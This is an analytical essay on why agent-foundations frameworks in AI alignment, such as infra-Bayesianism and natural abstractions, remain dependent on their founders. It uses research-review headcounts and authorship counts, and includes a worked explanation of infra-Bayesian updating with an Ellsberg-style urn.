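# Why theories of agency in AI alignment stay tied to their founders

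## The theories in question and the setting they grew up in

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Agent foundations is a small branch of it that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they reason, where an agent is any system that models the world and uses the model to act towards a goal. Its practitioners hope this work will support alignment. Since 2014 they have proposed several frameworks, which are sets of definitions, notation and guiding questions that could support many results rather than a single theorem. Most of these frameworks still depend on their one or two founders, who do most of the research, teaching and error-checking, and the work would largely stop if they did.

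### Why some researchers want a theory first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They doubt that even extensive testing can establish this. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a search that mutates and recombines candidate designs) to make an oscillator. The algorithm found a design that used the tracks of a circuit board as a crude radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the seemingly relevant features of the board would never have produced that design. A system more capable than its programmers would have many more such options. So before anyone trusts such a system, Soares and Fallenstein want a formal account of exactly what problem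 it should solve and why it should be expected to solve it.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to show how such an account helps. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the full tree, but without the idea of it a programmer would struggle to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory, but they want theory to come first where mistakes can kill people.

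Vanessa Kosoy, a former software engineer who now works on alignment theory, gives three reasons of her own for developing a mathematical theory in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). First, researchers can prove that a design is aligned within a mathematical model, much as cryptographers prove a protocol secure, which leaves only the question of whether the model's assumptions hold. Second, experimental data alone gives little confidence about new scales and architectures. Third, a theory supplies vocabulary that is useful even without calculations, as "heat" and "entropy" are for thinking about engines.

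The need for theory is less obvious than these arguments suggest. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that evolution produced human brains without any such theory, and AI companies have trained very capable systems without an agreed theory of what an agent is. The dispute is over whether anyone can make such systems reliably safe without one.

### The frameworks

Much of the theory begins from AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in. It gives an environment computed by a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler environments count for more, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under those weights. But AIXI is uncomputable, so it does not consider any environment that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states that in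 such an environment, guarantees that assume the agent considers the true environment do not apply. One obvious repair is to predict the agent's actions by the same rule as its observations. Researchers had mostly assumed, without proof, that this would fail. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives both positive and negative results on this approach.

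The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the earliest of the frameworks. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda came out in December 2014, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Six supporting papers covered topics such as decision theory and corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that accepts correction. The agenda had several contributors from the start, so its founder is closer to an institution than a person.

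In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) took up one of MIRI's problems, which was how to assign probabilities to statements that a reasoner could work out but has not yet, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow that kind of doubt. If the statement is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in it as in 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices on a stock market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices are acceptable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profit from them. They constructed an algorithm that meets this standard but called it "ultimately impractical", since it uses its resources inefficiently and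 its guarantees hold only in the long run.

In their 2019 survey, Demski and Garrabrant regrouped MIRI's problems around the question of how an agent can reason well when it is part of the world it reasons about. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she wants to change and is smaller than it. For Emmy, even choice is hard to define. Suppose an agent can take five dollars or ten, and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the five earns five dollars and taking the ten earns nothing, it takes the five. The claim about the ten is then true only because the agent never takes the ten. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that an agent of this kind will find such a proof if it searches long enough.

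Kosoy first described her learning-theoretic agenda in a 2018 forum post. She wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and she organises the work as a list of AIXI's defects, such as its need for unlimited computation and its inability to value anything it doesn't directly observe. Her main tool is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel and published in a sequence of posts starting in 2020. She explained on AXRP, a podcast on alignment research, that it addresses non-realizable settings, which are learning problems where the true environment is not among the hypotheses the learner can consider. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, so it can fix some features of the world and leave the rest open.

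John Wentworth, whom AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* introduces as an independent researcher, runs a programme on natural abstractions, which is about concepts. He came to the subject through bacteria and financial markets, which people describe as having goals and beliefs although nobody knows how to identify them from the underlying dynamics. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 forum post, he proposed that for most physical systems, a small summary contains everything relevant to distant events. For example, one can predict a gearbox from each gear's angle of rotation and ignore the atoms. He also proposed that many kinds of mind will come to use roughly the same summaries as their concepts. If so, the things people care about would have recognisable counterparts inside an AI.

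*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes part of this idea precise. In its setup, two agents make identical predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, and each agent's variable accounts for everything the observations have in common. The first agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's turns out to be, exactly when each observation on its own determines hers. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example of such a variable, since any chunk of the gas reveals it and, once it is known, distant chunks carry no further information about one another.

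Scott Garrabrant, who was also a lead author on logical induction and embedded agency, developed finite factored sets. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, a long paper from MIRI, Garrabrant (2021) asked how far statistics alone can reveal the order of events. With Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, one can already infer an order in time from correlations, but someone must first supply the variables. Garrabrant starts from a bare set of possible outcomes and considers every way to write it as a product of factors. Four outcomes allow four ways: a single variable with four values, or one of three pairs of two-valued variables. One variable precedes another when the factors that determine it are only some of the factors that determine the other. His main theorem connects this structure to data by showing that a combinatorial relation between variables holds exactly when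 they are conditionally independent under every probability distribution on the factored set.

Heuristic arguments come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded to align future machine learning systems with human interests. When nobody knows of a connection between two events, mathematicians often presume there is none and multiply the two probabilities. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) wanted to make this habit rigorous in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. A number below N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so there should be about N/(ln N)² numbers x below N for which x and x + 2 are both prime. The same reasoning gives the same figure for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbours is even. A good estimator should therefore presume independence until someone points out a connection. Christiano and colleagues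 listed six properties they wanted in an estimator and knew of no estimator that had them all.

ARC hopes to apply such estimates to neural networks, and now treats the question of how often a model will cause a catastrophe as an estimation problem. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, the current target is a method whose predictions about a network's outputs are provably at least as accurate as those from sampling. This is more a theory of how to explain trained systems than a theory of agents, but like logical induction, it addresses the problem of how to reason well without a proof.

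### Forums, institutes and independent researchers

Researchers in this area publish mostly on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. There are exceptions, such as MIRI's agenda, which appeared in a Springer anthology in 2017. But even the formal papers draw on forum writing, and Demski and Garrabrant cite at least ten LessWrong posts. Wentworth and Lorell list LessWrong profiles and personal e-mail addresses on their first page, where a university affiliation would normally appear.

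The founders' jobs are unusual too. MIRI and ARC are small nonprofits, and Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI when she spoke to AXRP. Wentworth began testing his hypothesis with a grant from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund, and his plan covered at least the next six months.

Comments from other users provide much of the feedback that referees give elsewhere. Kosoy thanks Demski and Wentworth, among others, for reading a draft of her 2023 post, so the founders do read one another's work. One reviewer on the forum called Wentworth's 2021 project "very worthy" but complained that beginners would find the post hard to follow. A founder can publish an unfinished idea quickly and hear objections from anyone. But no editor assigns a reader to check the proofs, and a young academic probably gains little from extending a forum post.

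### A field without a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the achievements that a scientific community accepts as its models. These achievements show newcomers which questions matter, which methods to use and what counts as an answer. Kuhn observed that before a field has a paradigm, rival schools compete and each writer feels obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. His examples include optics before Newton and electricity before Franklin. Once a field has a paradigm, textbooks cover the foundations, and researchers can write short papers for colleagues who already accept them.

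Agent foundations looks like a field at the earlier stage. Its founders disagree even about expected utility, the principle that a rational agent picks the action with the best probability-weighted outcome. Kosoy lists it as a "nonproblem", mainly because so much fruitful theory rests on it. Wentworth said on AXRP that even an ideal financial market, from which nobody can extract free money, need not behave like an expected utility maximiser. He takes this as a strong hint that something is wrong with the standard mathematics of ideal agents. As long as nobody knows which features of agency a theory can safely ignore, people can reasonably try several incompatible starting points, and the existence of rivals is not evidence against any of them.

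Kuhn's account explains why there are several frameworks. It explains less well why so few people work on each one, since the old schools of optics and electricity had followers as well as founders.

### The puzzle

As of December 2026, MIRI's agenda is twelve years old, Kosoy's is eight, and natural abstractions and finite factored sets are about five. Peers have praised some of this work. Garrabrant, for example, has publicly endorsed Wentworth's programme, and dozens of later posts and comments link to its 2021 statement. Yet *Natural abstractions*, another entry in the same online review, estimates that only one to ten full-time equivalents work on that programme, and MIRI no longer has an agent foundations team. In *Returning to ARC*, by contrast, ARC's executive director expects the organisation to grow rapidly.

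There are six main candidate explanations for the small numbers:

- The notation is so unfamiliar that learning a framework takes more time than most researchers will spend.
- Newcomers have too few textbooks, courses and willing explainers to learn the material without the founder.
- Founders have not stated their open problems clearly enough for an outsider to pick one up and know when it is solved.
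- Funders have mostly given grants to individuals, which creates few lasting jobs where successors could train.
- Founders would rather pursue their own direction than recruit and supervise other people.
- The theories have not earned wider use, and researchers who stay away have judged them correctly.

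## What founder dependence is and how to measure it

The six explanations all try to account for founder dependence. A framework is founder-dependent if its research, teaching and error-checking would largely stop without its founder, the person or pair who originated it and set its first questions. It does not matter whether the founder stops because of illness, a new job or a loss of interest. Founder dependence comes in degrees. Nobody can observe it directly while the founder is still working, because it concerns what would happen if the founder stopped, and a small staff is only a rough sign of it.

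Much of the evidence on founder dependence comes from outsiders, people whom the founder neither employs nor directs. A theory has uptake when outsiders use or extend it. A paid assistant may eventually know the theory well enough to continue it alone, but that work does not show that anyone else has found the theory worth learning.

### What it is not

A research agenda that is small, new, wrong or led by a dominant figure can look founder-dependent without being so. Several useful examples come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual list of research agendas. For most agendas, the review names some of the people involved, lists recent output and estimates the labour in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time.

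A framework can be small without depending on one person. In the 2023 edition, Gavin, who signs only a first name, gave four to eight FTE for causal foundations, which uses causal models to study what agents have an incentive to do. That range came from a comment by a member of the group, who said it depended on how one counted the time various PhD students spent on the work. Gavin named five researchers. If any one of them had left, the others could probably have carried on.

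New ideas have few users at first, but some gain users quickly. Inoculation prompting is a training method in which developers ask a model for mild misbehaviour so that it does not become more inclined to misbehave in general. Two papers with that name in the title appear in the 2025 edition, one led by Daniel Tan and one by Nevan Wichers. Infra-Bayesianism has been public since 2020, so newness no longer explains much of why it has few users.

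Founder dependence does not make a theory wrong, because the number of people who use a theory is at best indirect evidence of whether it is true. Chemists across eighteenth-century Europe worked with phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, while Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance had almost no users in his lifetime.

A large group can also have a dominant leader. Chris Olah leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what trained networks are computing. But Neel Nanda and others do related research at Google DeepMind, and Michael Hanna and colleagues have released tools for tracing the computations inside a model. If Olah retired, Anthropic would lose a great deal, but this kind of research would continue.

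### Four tests

Four questions help to estimate what would happen without the founder:

- Does work continue if the founder leaves?
- Do outsiders prove new results?
- Do outsiders teach the framework?
- Do outsiders find and fix errors in it?

Some of these are harder than others. A careful reader can explain a theory without being able to add to it. Proving a theorem takes more skill, and checking someone else's proof takes similar skill but earns less credit. A founder's departure would be the most informative event, but most of the founders are still at work.

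The closest thing to a departure happened at MIRI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) put MIRI's agent foundations team in a "graveyard" of inactive agendas and noted that some members continued to work on alignment elsewhere. A year later, Arb Research named only Abram Demski under tiling agents, the study of how an agent could modify itself without losing its goals. Some of the research outlived the team because people like Demski continued it, so we can learn little from this case about what would happen if they stopped.

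### The tests applied to infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism does best on teaching. Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy gave the first full account of the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They now advise newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, because the sequence's notation is obsolete and they did not write it with teaching in mind. The Alignment Forum's index page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists two more introductions, an elementary one by a user called CharlesRW and a rewrite of about 12,000 words by a user called Lorxus. A newcomer can now learn the basics without asking Kosoy or Appel.

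There is less evidence of new results from other people, but there is some. Kosoy discussed infra-Bayesian physicalism with Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). This extension of the theory deals with naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a variant, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. A user called Yegreg had already applied the original version to quantum mechanics. Both posts extend the theory rather than explain it, so judged only by authorship, infra-Bayesianism passes this test.

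The authors' independence is harder to judge. In 2023 Gavin listed MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, among the funders of Kosoy's agenda. Some of the later authors may therefore have started under her direction. If so, their work shows that Kosoy can train people, which matters for the theory's survival, but it does not count as uptake in the strict sense.

Gelb's work is partly teaching and partly mathematics. One of her posts contains a proof of a theorem about Newcombian problems, in which the environment can respond to the agent's whole policy, not only its past actions. A standard example is a predictor who fills a box with money only if it expects the agent not to take a second box. The theorem relates a class of these problems to a generalised version of the decision processes used in reinforcement learning. Gelb credits the theorem to Appel and Kosoy,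 so in this case her contribution was to make the founders' result readable.

The main example of error-checking is David Matolcsi, who published a non-technical explanation of infra-Bayesianism in 2023. *Infra-Bayesianism*, the LessWrong version of the index, lists it along with his *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*. So at least one person besides the founders has studied the theory closely and criticized it. But he is the only critic the compilers list for Kosoy's agenda in any of the three editions. There may be others, since Arb Research warns that its coverage of critiques is probably "severely lacking". A critical review also doesn't necessarily check the proofs line by line. Gelb's posts may do more of that checking, since anyone who writes out every step of a proof is likely to notice a gap.

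Nobody knows yet whether the work would continue without Kosoy and Appel. Arb Research lists Kosoy, Appel and Gergely Szücs under the learning-theoretic agenda. If both founders stopped, only Szücs would remain on that list, though Gelb and Ogren are possible successors. The existing introductions would still be useful, but it is doubtful that this group could set the direction of the whole programme.

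An outsider can become a founder, as Appel did. In the introduction to the 2020 sequence, Appel recalls finding Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models" interesting and planning to write them up in one short post. The two then worked together for five months and developed infra-Bayesianism. If recruits who contribute this much count as founders, a framework can gain a major researcher and still appear as dependent on its founders as before.

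### The tests applied to natural abstractions

Natural abstractions has attracted more critics than infra-Bayesianism but fewer clear extensions. In both 2024 and 2025 the compilers listed four critiques of it, by Chan and colleagues, Soto, Harwood and Soares, so people outside the programme are evidently reading it closely enough to object. Among the programme's outputs, rather than its critiques, the 2024 edition also lists *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post about the effect of mixing a small amount of one probability distribution into another. This suggests that the programme's own researchers look for weaknesses too.

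Outsiders have done less to build on Wentworth's definitions. The clearest recent advance, *Natural Latents*, is by Wentworth himself and Lorell. Sam Eisenstat has published a theory of concepts called condensation, which Demski has written about, and Fernando Rosas studies how higher levels of organisation emerge from symmetries. Arb Research groups all of this under natural abstractions because it addresses similar questions, but a theory like Eisenstat's can address those questions without being part of Wentworth's framework.

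As for teaching, critics gave the fullest outside account. If Wentworth stopped, Lorell could probably continue the work on natural latents. Eisenstat and Rosas would presumably keep working too, but on research they would be doing anyway.

### What the headcounts show

The three editions give rough estimates of how many people work on each agenda. Brain-like AGI safety is Steven Byrnes's attempt to learn how the brain produces social and moral instincts, in the hope that something similar could guide an AI. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Reverse engineering means breaking a trained network into components and trying to work out what each one computes.

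| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | People named in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 | Kosoy, Appel, Szücs |
| Natural abstractions | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 | Wentworth and four others |
| Tiling agents | no entry | no entry | 1–10 | Demski |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1 | 1 | 1–5 | Byrnes |
| Developmental interpretability | 10 | 10+? | 10–50 | Five people and the organisation Timaeus |
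| Reverse engineering | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 | Many, at several organisations |

The gap between the founder-led theories and the two kinds of interpretability is too wide to be explained by estimation error. Even if Arb Research had missed half of the people on Kosoy's agenda, six FTE would still be a small fraction of the figure for reverse engineering.

The trends are less clear. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda grew from two FTE to three and then stayed there. Arb Research estimates that the whole field grows by about 20% a year, a rate at which two people would become 2.9 after two years. The agenda therefore grew about as fast as the field, but it started so small that this meant gaining one person. Further growth has been hard to fund. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for her group and raised nothing.

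For natural abstractions, the change from "2?" to "1–10" might reflect growth or only a vaguer estimate. The list of names grew from Wentworth alone in 2023 to four people in 2024 and five in 2025, but some of this increase came from moving people between categories. Paul Colognese, who was added in 2024, was already in the 2023 edition under a type of interpretability. The rise in the range for brain-like AGI safety is no stronger evidence of growth, since Byrnes is the only person named in all three years.

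Lasting three years may itself be significant. Gavin wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had changed completely over the previous five years. Kosoy, Wentworth and Byrnes have all kept their agendas going since then. A committed founder can protect a framework from changes in fashion, even if the same commitment leaves it dependent on one person.

### Why the headcounts need caution

The compilers acknowledge that their estimates are rough. They are not specialists in most of the subjects, and they spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. They used public information, so they could have missed private collaborations. Gavin warned readers of the 2023 edition that it probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

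Some errors were found because the researchers affected pointed them out. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* first listed Alex Altair's agent foundations project at 1–10 FTE. In a comment on the review, Altair corrected this to 2, averaged over the year, and the compilers changed the entry. One correction cannot establish that other ranges are also too generous, but it shows how little "1–10" reveals about a small project. A single oversight can also remove an agenda with one researcher from the record. The first version of the review left out Byrnes's agenda, and the compilers added it after he pointed this out.

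Someone from AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, reported a more worrying error in the 2025 edition. It listed three of the company's outputs under titles that did not exist, although the links led to real work. The same entry cited a critique that seemed to be entirely invented, with a placeholder where the link should be. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible and did not know how many other entries had the same fault. Arb Research had used language models to extract and sort information about papers, and people then reviewed the results. The entries on agent theories may be fine, and Ogren's post also appears in LessWrong's own index. But anyone who counts papers from these lists should check that each one is real.

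The agenda is also a problematic unit of measurement. The 2024 compilers called it "an odd unit" and admitted that they left out exploratory research without a manifesto, which favours founders who write manifestos. Kosoy has published a named programme with a list of problems, so she gets her own entry. A researcher who studies the internals of neural networks goes into a category with a hundred others, whether or not they agree about anything. Part of the gap between 3 FTE and 100–200 FTE therefore comes from comparing one person's programme with a type of activity.

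Arb Research tried to reduce this effect in 2025 by grouping agendas more by type of solution and less by "charisma". One-name entries still appeared, and some are misleading because the names are examples, not a complete staff list. Demski is the only person named under tiling agents, but the entry's four outputs include one by James Payor and another by a user called beren. Adding up the entries would count some people twice, since the same person can appear in several. Demski is also listed under general agent foundations, and Wentworth under research on how powerful agents behave.

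### Counting authors

A better measure is the share of a framework's papers that have no founder among the authors. It doesn't require guessing anyone's working hours, and other people can check it. It also distinguishes dependence on the founder from having few researchers, since the share will be high if three people work on a framework and each publishes independently, but zero if thirty people only ever publish with the founder.

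Arb Research's list of 2025 outputs from the learning-theoretic agenda, for example, includes four papers and posts with named authors, not counting a LessWrong index page. Kosoy wrote *Ambiguous Online Learning* alone and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* with Appel. Ogren wrote *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Gelb wrote *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which explains the motivation for the theory.

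Two of the four have no founder among the authors, so the share is 50%. If only new research counts, Gelb's post drops out and the share falls to one in three. Counting Appel as a founder doesn't change the share, because Appel and Kosoy wrote their paper together. Half is more than one might expect for an agenda with three full-time equivalents. But with only four items, one more paper would move the share to 40% or 60%, so a serious count should cover several years.

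The same measure gives a strange result for natural abstractions. The review's website entry, *Natural abstractions*, has eight outputs with full author lists. Wentworth is an author of only one, *Natural Latents*, so the share without a founder is seven out of eight, or 88%. That would make this one of the most independent frameworks in the field.

That result depends on what the compilers chose to include. One of the seven is a paper on representational alignment with 33 authors, and another introduces the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world. The compilers also list both topics under "see also", as related to natural abstractions. A third is a paper on factored space models whose first author is Scott Garrabrant, and it belongs with his work on finite factored sets. The remaining four are Eisenstat's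 paper on condensation, Demski's post about it, and a paper and a talk by Rosas. If none of the seven uses Wentworth's definitions, *Natural Latents* is the only work left to count and the share falls from 88% to zero.

The count therefore needs a rule for which papers belong to a framework, and the rule should be set before anyone looks at who wrote them. A reasonable rule is to include a paper only if it uses the framework's definitions or theorems to explain, prove or test something. Applying it means reading the papers, which takes more work than copying a list.

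Author lists can overstate or understate founder dependence. A laboratory head who signs every paper makes a group look more dependent than it is. So does a joint paper by a founder and a newcomer if it counts as founder work even though the newcomer proved the main theorem. Dependence may be understated when a student publishes alone on a problem that the founder chose, with weekly advice from the founder. Acknowledgements and funding statements can help identify such cases. For infra-Bayesianism, the most useful next step would be to find out which of the other authors Kosoy has mentored or paid, and whether they continued to publish on the theory after that support ended.

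## Unfamiliar notation and the cost of learning a framework

Perhaps outsiders stay away from these frameworks simply because they are hard to read. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A framework has its own objects and symbols.
2. An outsider needs months to learn them.
3. Until then, the outsider can't tell whether the framework is useful.
4. So most outsiders stop early, and only the founder and a few determined readers are left.

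Months of study alone are not much of a deterrent. Physics students spend years on quantum mechanics because they know beforehand what physicists do with it. The difficulty of learning a framework explains why it stays tied to its founders only if readers have to put in the effort before they can find out what the framework is for. Infra-Bayesianism is a good test case because its notation is heavy and its founders have been frank about the trouble this causes.

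### Credal sets and worst-case choice

A Bayesian reasoner usually describes uncertainty with a single probability distribution, which gives every event an exact probability. The evidence often doesn't justify that much precision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of global warming, where it is hard to see why anyone's probability that temperatures will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 rather than 0.7497. An imprecise reasoner instead uses a set of distributions, like a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion.

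Infra-Bayesianism starts from credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and closed if it contains its limit points. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, and we know only that at most 25 are red. The credal set then contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 1/4.

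The best action often differs from one distribution in a credal set to another, so the agent needs a rule for choosing. Kosoy described her rule to Filan as maximising the minimal expected value. For each action, the agent finds the expected value under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest. It then picks the action whose lowest value is highest, as if an adversary were going to choose the distribution. Appel and Kosoy call this adversary Murphy.

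Planning for the worst case need not make the agent paranoid, because it assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. Each credal set is only one hypothesis, and the agent can assign ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses. If one of them caps the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds at a low value, the agent can learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly.

Kosoy uses credal sets to handle the non-realizable setting. She explained on AXRP (2021) that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them and cannot fit inside its own hypothesis space. A credal set only has to describe part of the world, such as every other bit in a data stream being 0.

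### An urn that makes an agent break its plan

Worst-case choice causes problems when the agent learns something. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, demonstrate this with a puzzle adapted from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. In a version with slightly different numbers, an urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent wins a prize worth 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on black or red and wins the same prize for a correct guess.

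Let p be the probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red has probability 1/3, and yellow has 2/3 − p. Before the draw, the agent compares two plans:

- "Bet black if not yellow" wins on black or yellow, with probability p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3.
- "Bet red if not yellow" wins on red or yellow, with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p, which could be as low as 1/3.

The agent therefore plans to bet on black, which guarantees 2/3 whatever the urn contains.

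Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard assumption is that it updates each distribution in the set separately. The probability of black becomes p/(1/3 + p), which lies between 0 and 2/3. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + p), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The worst-case probabilities are now 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so the agent bets on red. This breaks its own plan, even though the plan had already allowed for learning that the ball is not yellow.

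Betting on black was safe because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, and yellow wins in any case. Once the agent has updated each distribution separately, the set no longer records how much yellow was contributing, so the possibility of an urn with no black balls makes the bet look disastrous.

The agent's choice can flip even if the agent isn't totally ignorant. In Hanany and Klibanoff's own urn, 40 of the 120 balls have a known colour, and the agent's probabilities for each of the other two colours correspond to between 30 and 50 balls. Before the draw, the guaranteed values are 2/3 for the uncertain colour and 7/12 for the known one. Afterwards they are 3/7 and 4/9, so the agent switches from the uncertain colour to the known one.

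### Keeping the value of the lost branch

In ordinary updating, the agent deletes the probability of everything it has ruled out, then scales up what remains so that it adds to 1. Appel and Kosoy keep the deletion but also record the expected value on the branches the agent has ruled out. The result is an a-measure, a pair (m, b). Here m is a measure, which assigns non-negative weights that need not add to 1, and b is a non-negative constant equal to the recorded value. To evaluate a bet, the agent multiplies each remaining payoff by its weight in m, adds these up, and then adds b.

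In the urn, each value of p gives one such pair. The measure m puts 1/3 on red and p on black, and the constant b is 2/3 − p, the value yellow would have had. Betting on black is worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3. Betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p, which is 1/3 in the worst case. These are the same sums as before the draw, so the agent still bets on black.

| Stage | Guaranteed by black | Guaranteed by red | Choice |
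|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 2/3 | 1/3 | Black |
| After "not yellow", updating each distribution separately | 0 | 1/3 | Red |
| After "not yellow", keeping yellow's value | 2/3 | 1/3 | Black |

Appel and Kosoy still scale the result, but only once for the whole set. They subtract the lowest possible value of a sure loser, then divide by the gap between the lowest values of a sure winner and a sure loser. Here the sure loser is worth 2/3 − p, which is 0 at its lowest, and the sure winner is always worth 1. Scaling therefore subtracts 0 and divides by 1, which leaves the result unchanged.

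Suppose instead that a yellow draw always loses. The constant is then 0 for every p. Before scaling, black guarantees 0 and red guarantees 1/3, so the agent bets on red, as it would have planned. In both versions the agent ends up choosing between the same two bets on the same balls. The right choice depends on a prize it can no longer win, so no rule that considers only the remaining possibilities can get both versions right.

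Diffractor and Vanessa introduced the constant with a coin game. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In one, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, and when the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees 0.5.

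Once the coin has landed heads, either answer might earn 0, so an agent that discards the tails branch has no reason to prefer one answer over the other. The tails branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. If the agent still counts those amounts, saying "tails" guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25, the same values it used when planning.

### From the pair to the full theory

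The urn example requires only fractions, but the full theory requires much more. Its central object, the infradistribution, is a set of such pairs that meets seven conditions. Several conditions ensure that two sets count as the same hypothesis if they give the same worst-case value for every payoff. To achieve this, Appel and Kosoy add every pair that could never affect a worst case. Some of the added pairs contain negative weights, and this more general kind of pair is called an sa-measure.

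They then prove that every infradistribution corresponds to exactly one function h, which gives each bet its worst-case value. Ordinary expected value is linear, so a bet that combines half of one bet and half of another is worth the average of the two. The function h is only concave, so the combination is worth at least the average. In the urn, a bet on black alone guarantees 0, as does a bet on yellow alone, but half a bet on each guarantees 1/3 because black and yellow together always make up two thirds of the balls.

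With h, the entire update fits in one formula. Let g be the payoff on the ruled-out branch and f the payoff on the remaining one, and write h(f, g) for the worst-case value of the combined bet. The value of f after the update is

[h(f, g) − h(0, g)] / [h(1, g) − h(0, g)].

For the urn, with g = 1 on yellow, a bet on black gives (2/3 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 2/3. The notation lets Appel and Kosoy carry ideas such as products and conditional distributions over from ordinary probability, since an ordinary distribution is the case in which h is linear.

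The framework is hard to learn because a reader has to absorb so much of this before reaching an application. The post after the introduction opens with a list of about 30 symbols and assumes knowledge of topology and linear algebra. The introduction warns that the material requires "loading a tower of novel concepts" and is too much for one sitting. CharlesRW, who wrote *An elementary introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, placed the original at the level of a "math-major class in probability theory" and aimed for the level of a high-school class instead.

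Abram Demski has reported that readers "bounced off" the sequence. One reader commented after four posts that they still couldn't put into words what an inframeasure was, and wrongly guessed that it might be a Bayesian model of other Bayesian agents. That reader still couldn't judge the theory after a good deal of work, which is consistent with the argument.

Nobody has measured how long the theory takes to learn, so "months" is a guess, but some evidence supports it. The editor of a newsletter on alignment research wrote that he had finally understood the sequence well enough to summarise it, thanks to Kosoy's interview on AXRP, which came out more than six months after the sequence. In his 2023 review, David Matolcsi repeated Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the theory.

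### New ideas and new names

Many people outside AI alignment already knew a large part of this material. People in statistics, engineering, economics and philosophy use imprecise probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Economists have used worst-case choice over a set of distributions at least since Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for it in 1989. Appel and Kosoy acknowledged in 2020 that they had worked out some of these ideas independently before learning of the earlier work.

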